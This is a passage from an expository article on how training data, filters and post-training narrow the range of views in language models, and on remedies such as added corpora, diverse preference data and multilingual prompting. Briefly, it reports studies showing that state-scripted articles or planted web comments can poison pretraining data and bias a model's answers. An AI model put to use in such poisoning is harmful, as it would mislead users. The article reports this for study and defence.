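which never exceeds about 1.64 × E. The newest text is a smaller part of the total each time, so each round adds less error than the one before. Their experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when data accumulated. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found only minor deterioration when they kept 10% of the original data.

Wikipedia is unusually well suited to this remedy because its page histories record when each passage appeared. A developer can keep a version from before chatbots became common, and Olmo 3's developers still used one from March 2023. But old versions don't cover later events. The mathematical result also limits only average error, so a model could still lose some rare views.

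### Knowledge collapse among people

People can lose rare knowledge even if models don't deteriorate. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, uses a computer model in which knowledge forms a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. Each person chooses between learning from the whole curve at full price and learning at a discount from an AI system that covers only the middle. What they learn then shapes public beliefs. When the AI discount was 20%, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount.

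The result depends on the assumption that AI systems leave out the tails of the curve, since easier access to the whole curve would not cause this harm. Wright and colleagues found that models' claims have become more diverse, which suggests that the missing part may be shrinking. People in Peterson's model can also learn that unusual knowledge is valuable and put more effort into getting it, which limits the collapse. For encyclopedia readers, that effort might mean opening an article and following its references.

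### One model or several?

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether having several models slows the deterioration. They randomly divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its own portion and then generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled the output, divided it equally among the copies and trained them again, for ten rounds. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted genuine Wikipedia text.

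A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it then deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models, with about 50,000 tokens each, started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best in both model families tested. With models nearly three times as large, the best number of models rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the AI text with original Wikipedia text in each round improved the results, especially for the single model, but had little effect on the best number of models.

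Hodel and West suggest that a model learns more from other models' text than from its own. They also point out that dividing the data among models means each trains on less text, which helps once most of that text is bad. Part of the benefit may therefore come from less exposure to bad data rather than from a variety of models.

The experiment provides little evidence about how many encyclopedias or AI companies the world needs. The models differed only in which random portion of the same encyclopedia they had trained on, so none represented a distinct school of thought. The test also measured prediction, and a set of models could predict Wikipedia's text well while reproducing all of its omissions.

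## What widens the range of views?

To restore what an encyclopedia's editors left out, someone has to add the missing text to the encyclopedia, the rest of the training data or the prompt. Dividing the encyclopedia among several models can't restore it. Other remedies only bring out views that a model has already learned.

### Writing the missing articles

Volunteers in Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red write missing biographies of women. According to their project page, they aim to raise women's share of all biographies but have no target percentage. That share rose by about four and a half percentage points on English Wikipedia between 2014 and 2025, though other projects contributed too. Across all language editions, it was 19.9% in February 2020, according to *Visibility layers*, and another 10% of biographies had no gender recorded.

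Starting from Huq and Ciampaglia's count, volunteers would have to add about 137,000 biographies of women, and none of men, to bring women's share to 25%. At 600 tokens each, these biographies would make up about one token in 70,000 of Olmo 3's training text, which is probably too little for a model to learn much about most of these women.

The best evaluation of such work compared biographies from two feminist groups' editing events with 8,000 other biographies. Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* reports that the events created articles about women and increased their page views. But readers still had more difficulty finding this material, according to infoDOCKET's 2022 post of the same title. That matters less for a model, which trains on an article whether or not other pages link to it. It could matter indirectly, because people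 are less likely to copy or discuss an article that is hard to find.

No comparable study appears to have measured how much supporting smaller language editions widens the range of views. The effect probably depends on who writes the articles, since translations of the English article on the Battle of Posada would carry over almost none of the evidence for the Hungarian account. Editors who read local sources could add that evidence, but they are harder to find than translators.

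### Books, archives and parliaments

Developers can also add text that web crawls miss. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. It includes old books and newspapers, government documents and scientific papers, with at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages. Less than 2% of the pages from the 1,000 largest sites in the web corpus FineWeb overlapped with the collection. Most of the collection is therefore new material for a model trained on the web, and much of it is unconsolidated.

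*The Common Pile v0.1* is mainly in English, but it contains British parliamentary debates since 1918 and millions of pages of US court decisions. In the debates, members of parliament argue for their own positions, which is how Mill thought opposing views should be heard. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the collection performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size.

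The out-of-copyright books in these collections are mostly old, so they overrepresent what people believed a century or more ago, including about women and colonised peoples. Scanning software also misreads old print, and Langlais and colleagues had to build tools to correct the errors. The Common Pile's developers report that their data produces considerably better models than Common Corpus does, although Common Corpus contains much less English, which may explain part of the difference. Both teams tested their models' abilities but not the range of views in the models' answers.

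Adding more languages raises a similar problem, because there may not be enough text. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 34 European languages and repeated the text of small languages up to about two and a half times. This increased the Latvian text from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion. They also gave every language a roughly equal share at the start and end of training. In the smaller languages, the model's output had up to ten times fewer linguistic errors than that of Google's Gemma 2, but the model did about as well as similar models on tests of knowledge. Repeating Latvian text can make a model more fluent in Latvian without adding any Latvian views to its training data.

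*FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that restricting training data to English made models trained on images and text worse at understanding other cultures, but raised their scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries. Leaving out other languages can therefore look like an improvement if models are tested only on those benchmarks.

### Changing the mix instead of discarding pages

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 subjects and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They trained 512 tiny models on different mixes of subjects, and another 512 on different mixes of formats, to predict which mix would do best on two benchmarks. A billion-parameter model trained on the predicted mix averaged 54.6% on nine tests, compared with 51.6% without it. Adding the mix to FineWeb-Edu's quality filter raised the average from 54.2% to 56.2%.

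The 1,024 trial models needed almost twice as much computing as the model they were meant to improve, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A developer can reuse the mix for much larger models, and the search then takes less computing relative to their training.

Quality filters change the mix of subjects and formats as a side effect, and Wettig and colleagues found that this change alone accounted for up to 84% of the improvement from FineWeb-Edu. A developer could therefore copy the filter's balance of subjects but draw pages at random within each subject. This would lose some performance but keep many pages that the filter would have discarded for their style. It wouldn't guarantee a wider range of views, since subject labels don't record which side a page takes. The mix that worked best on one benchmark also greatly increased the share of science and technology,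 so tuning the mix to ordinary benchmarks can leave less room for other subjects.

With enough computing power, developers might not need these filters. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the web and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of several sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, making many passes over the text. Small models did better when trained on filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually made better predictions when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, even when tested on a collection of educational pages.

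One study estimates that unfiltered text could become the best choice for a pool of 240 trillion tokens when training uses about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly a million times what the largest Olmo 3 model needed for pretraining, so developers will keep filtering for now. The study measured how well models predict text, and a model trained on an unfiltered corpus could do that well while giving more weight to spam than to minority views.

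### Checking whom a filter drops

Developers can at least test a filter before using it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters for offensive or sexual content on sentences from the web. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The list also flagged 99.3% of those about Central Americans, while the classifier that came with Dolma flagged only 8.1%. A rate close to 100% could come from a small number of similar pages, such as pornographic advertisements, but the difference between the two filters shows how much the choice of filter can affect what gets flagged.

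Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. This figure probably overstates the filters' error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Developers can still copy the method with little effort. They can count what share of the mentions of each group a filter removes, then ask people, preferably including members of the group, to read a sample of the removed text.

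### TildeOpen and Russian propaganda

Bergmanis and colleagues also had a reason to remove text that many Russian speakers would recognise as their government's view. They explain that propaganda from Russian state-controlled media fills the public web, and consequently AI systems, with falsehoods. European Union regulators have banned many of the sites responsible, and the developers removed those sites from the training data by web address.

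This left other Russian text that they considered strongly anti-Western or propaganda against Ukraine, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by shared words. They then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

A company that builds a model for the Baltic countries, where Russian disinformation is a security problem, has good reason to use the filter to keep it out. Waight and colleagues made a model's answers more favourable to China's government with only 6,400 Chinese state-scripted articles. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that some propaganda planted in web comments gets through standard filters.

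But the second step removed documents by subject, regardless of which side they took. Suppose a Russian corpus has 1,000 documents about the war in Ukraine, of which 800 repeat the government's account and 200 dispute it. A filter that removed only false claims would keep at least the 200, but a filter that removes the subject deletes all 1,000. It would delete an exiled journalist's report on a massacre along with the official denial, and a gay Russian's memoir along with an attack on gay people. The model can still learn about the war from the other 33 languages, but mostly from authors who describe Russian opinion from outside.

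The developers tested the model's grammar, reading, reasoning and exam knowledge, but those tests can't show how the filter affected its answers about the war. A less drastic approach would be to keep the bans on known state outlets and judge the remaining documents one at a time, using independent Russian-language media to check what the filter removes. That would take more work than deleting whole groups, and some propaganda would get through.

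### Preferences from more kinds of people

Post-training can favour a minority's preferred answer only if raters see such an answer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue that raters usually don't. They surveyed 15,000 people, chosen to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Respondents chose between several replies to everyday requests. For example, someone who mentions a loss might want a reply that refers to their faith, or a secular one.

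The participants' preferences varied widely within every country, but almost all of the 21 language models tested leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression when they answered in English. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four separate answers to the same request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Raters who want such an answer would have none to choose in the other 85% of these sets. If the chance of such an answer were the same for every request, about 4% of single answers would express traditional values.

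Instructing models to write four responses that represent diverse values raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%, and of values that emphasise economic and physical security from 30% to 53%. The instruction didn't name any of these values, so the models must already have learned them. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because it varies an answer's wording more than the values it expresses.

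Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. They also showed that standard training methods could teach a model any of the four values they tested when the candidate answers were generated with such an instruction. The same training methods mostly failed when the candidates were ordinary samples, even if the samples came from 21 different models.

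Even with varied raters, preference training can make a model express the view of a slight majority almost every time if the developer combines everyone's choices into one reward. The dataset lets developers train for several groups, but they still have to decide how to combine the groups' preferences.

### Rewarding different answers

Developers can also make variety part of the goal. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method called MoDA, which gives the same request to six copies of a model that differ only in a number, such as "role 3". Each answer earns a reward for quality. If its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers, it also earns a bonus of

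(1 − s)/2,

where s is its similarity to the closest of the other five answers. The threshold prevents the model from earning the bonus with nonsense.

In 100 requests for a shade of blue, the original 8-billion-parameter model named 18 different shades and the trained model named 40. The trained model's average score on general tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points, so the extra variety did not reduce accuracy. Users who want one ordinary answer can leave out the role number. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports success from rewarding quality and diversity together.

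These results may not apply to disputed questions. MoDA's tests of diversity used creative writing, scientific ideas and other open-ended requests, and its bonus depends on embeddings, which distinguish topics better than positions. At the similarities Wright and colleagues measured for their sentence about Claude Shannon, contradicting the sentence would earn a bonus of 0.03, while naming a different theory would earn about 0.1. A model trained this way on political questions might learn to change the subject instead of presenting the other side. A reward based on a list of positions would avoid this problem but would require someone to write the list.

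*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) instead trains models to match a target spread of answers. In 21 comparisons with base models, the trained versions matched the target better in ten, equally well in ten and worse in one. Ordinary post-training made the match worse. Spectrum tuning is better suited to imitating a population, but it reproduces the views of small minorities only as rarely as they occur. For a single answer that sets out several defensible views, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model to write the whole answer. An earlier method used models trained for different communities to write one view each and another model to combine them, which was slower and more complicated.

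### Asking for several answers

Users can get more variety without new training. In Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from an ordinary request. The researchers also tested one model family at each stage of post-training. After preference training, ordinary requests for poems kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity, while Verbalized Sampling kept 66.8%.

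Asking for probabilities may add less variety than asking for several answers. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for ordinary requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities, though the probabilities made more difference for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for many answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct answers when given a plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities.

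Either way, the method shows what the model learned in pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states, the stated probabilities closely followed how often each state's name appeared in a training corpus. If an encyclopedia had tilted that corpus towards drought as the explanation for the abandoned city, the list of explanations would favour drought too. Smaller models also wrote worse answers when asked for several at once.

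Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared how well a model describes public opinion with how well it reproduces it. They gave GPT-4o 100 questions from US opinion surveys. When it answered as 100 different people, about 46% of its answers would have had to change to match the real results. When it estimated how Americans had answered, the error was 22%. The model may have read published survey results, so the estimate doesn't prove that it could argue for each position.

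Jang and colleagues also found that people who need separate answers can reduce the error by 21% simply by changing the wording of the question and the order of the options each time. Some of the added variation may come from the model's sensitivity to wording rather than from differences of opinion.

### Asking in several languages

In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked models in English, Chinese and Japanese whether they agreed with statements that divide people, such as "It's wrong to keep your health a secret", and combined the three answers. The table shows how varied GPT-4o's answers were, from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly spread over the options).

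| Method | Agree or disagree | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Three rewordings in English | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| The same at a high temperature | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Three random personas | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| English, with a cue such as "Chinese-speaking" | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Three languages, with the same cue | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Three languages, with a name, birthplace and favourite food | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Three answers can only agree or split two to one, so a score of 0.25 means the answers split on roughly a quarter of the statements. Between 25% and 75% of the human annotators had agreed with each statement, so the model was still far less divided than people. In preliminary tests, changing the language without adding a cultural cue did not increase diversity.

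Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by about 5% for GPT-4o and one of the other three models. The choice of language also affected whether the added facts were true. Of the Chinese names the models gave for people in various professions, 87.6% belonged to real members of the profession when the prompt was in Chinese, compared with 73.3% when it was in English with a Chinese cue. Some of the apparent cultural diversity in an English answer can therefore be made up.

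In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had the model reason in another language but answer in English. The English answers covered more cultural knowledge and values. They were also more diverse, especially when the model treated the other language as very different from English.

All these prompts depend on what the model has learned. Retrieval can add something new, as it did in the study by Wright and colleagues, but if the search tool mostly fetches English Wikipedia, it mostly returns the account the model already learned.

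### A test before and after changing a corpus

A developer who adds an archive or removes a group of documents could check the effect on views as follows.

1. **Questions.** Choose 120 well-documented disputes and 120 obscure ones, and list the positions on each before training. Use scholarship, several language editions of Wikipedia and people who hold the views. Add 60 settled questions to catch false balance.
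2. **Models.** Train three small models on the old corpus and three on the new one, with the same number of tokens and different random seeds. Save each base model, then give all six the same post-training.
3. **Languages.** Ask in English and in at least two languages whose sources the change affects. Native speakers should check the questions.
4. **Sample size.** Collect 100 separate answers to each question at a temperature of 1. A position that a model takes in 3% of its answers then has a 95% chance of appearing. Also ask each post-trained model once to list every position it knows.
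5. **Baseline.** Compare the old and new models with each other, and compare models trained on the same corpus to see how much they differ by chance. On a subset of the questions, collect human answers too.
6. **Measure.** For each question, report the effective number of positions, the share of the most common one and the share of listed positions that appear. Report accuracy on the settled questions separately.

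The well-documented questions and the obscure questions each produce 12,000 answers per model and language. In the abandoned city example, about 11,000 answers were enough to detect the effect of repeating an encyclopedia summary six times. Real questions will differ from one another, so the developer should calculate the uncertainty across questions and not treat every answer as independent. The whole test needs about a million answers, fewer than the 1.7 million that Wright and colleagues collected.

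The list of positions should also state whose views it represents. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* reviewed 70 works and found four that tested whether answers covered the views of a general population, but none that tested this for particular countries or subgroups. A corpus change could easily improve coverage of American opinion while reducing coverage of Latvian opinion.

Developers can compare the samples with the lists to decide what to fix. If a position is missing from both, the model probably never learned it, and the developer needs different training text or retrieval. If the model lists the position but never takes it in the samples, a better prompt or different post-training may be enough. If the position appears in the base model's answers but not in the assistant's, adding more documents about it may not help until the developer changes the post-training.
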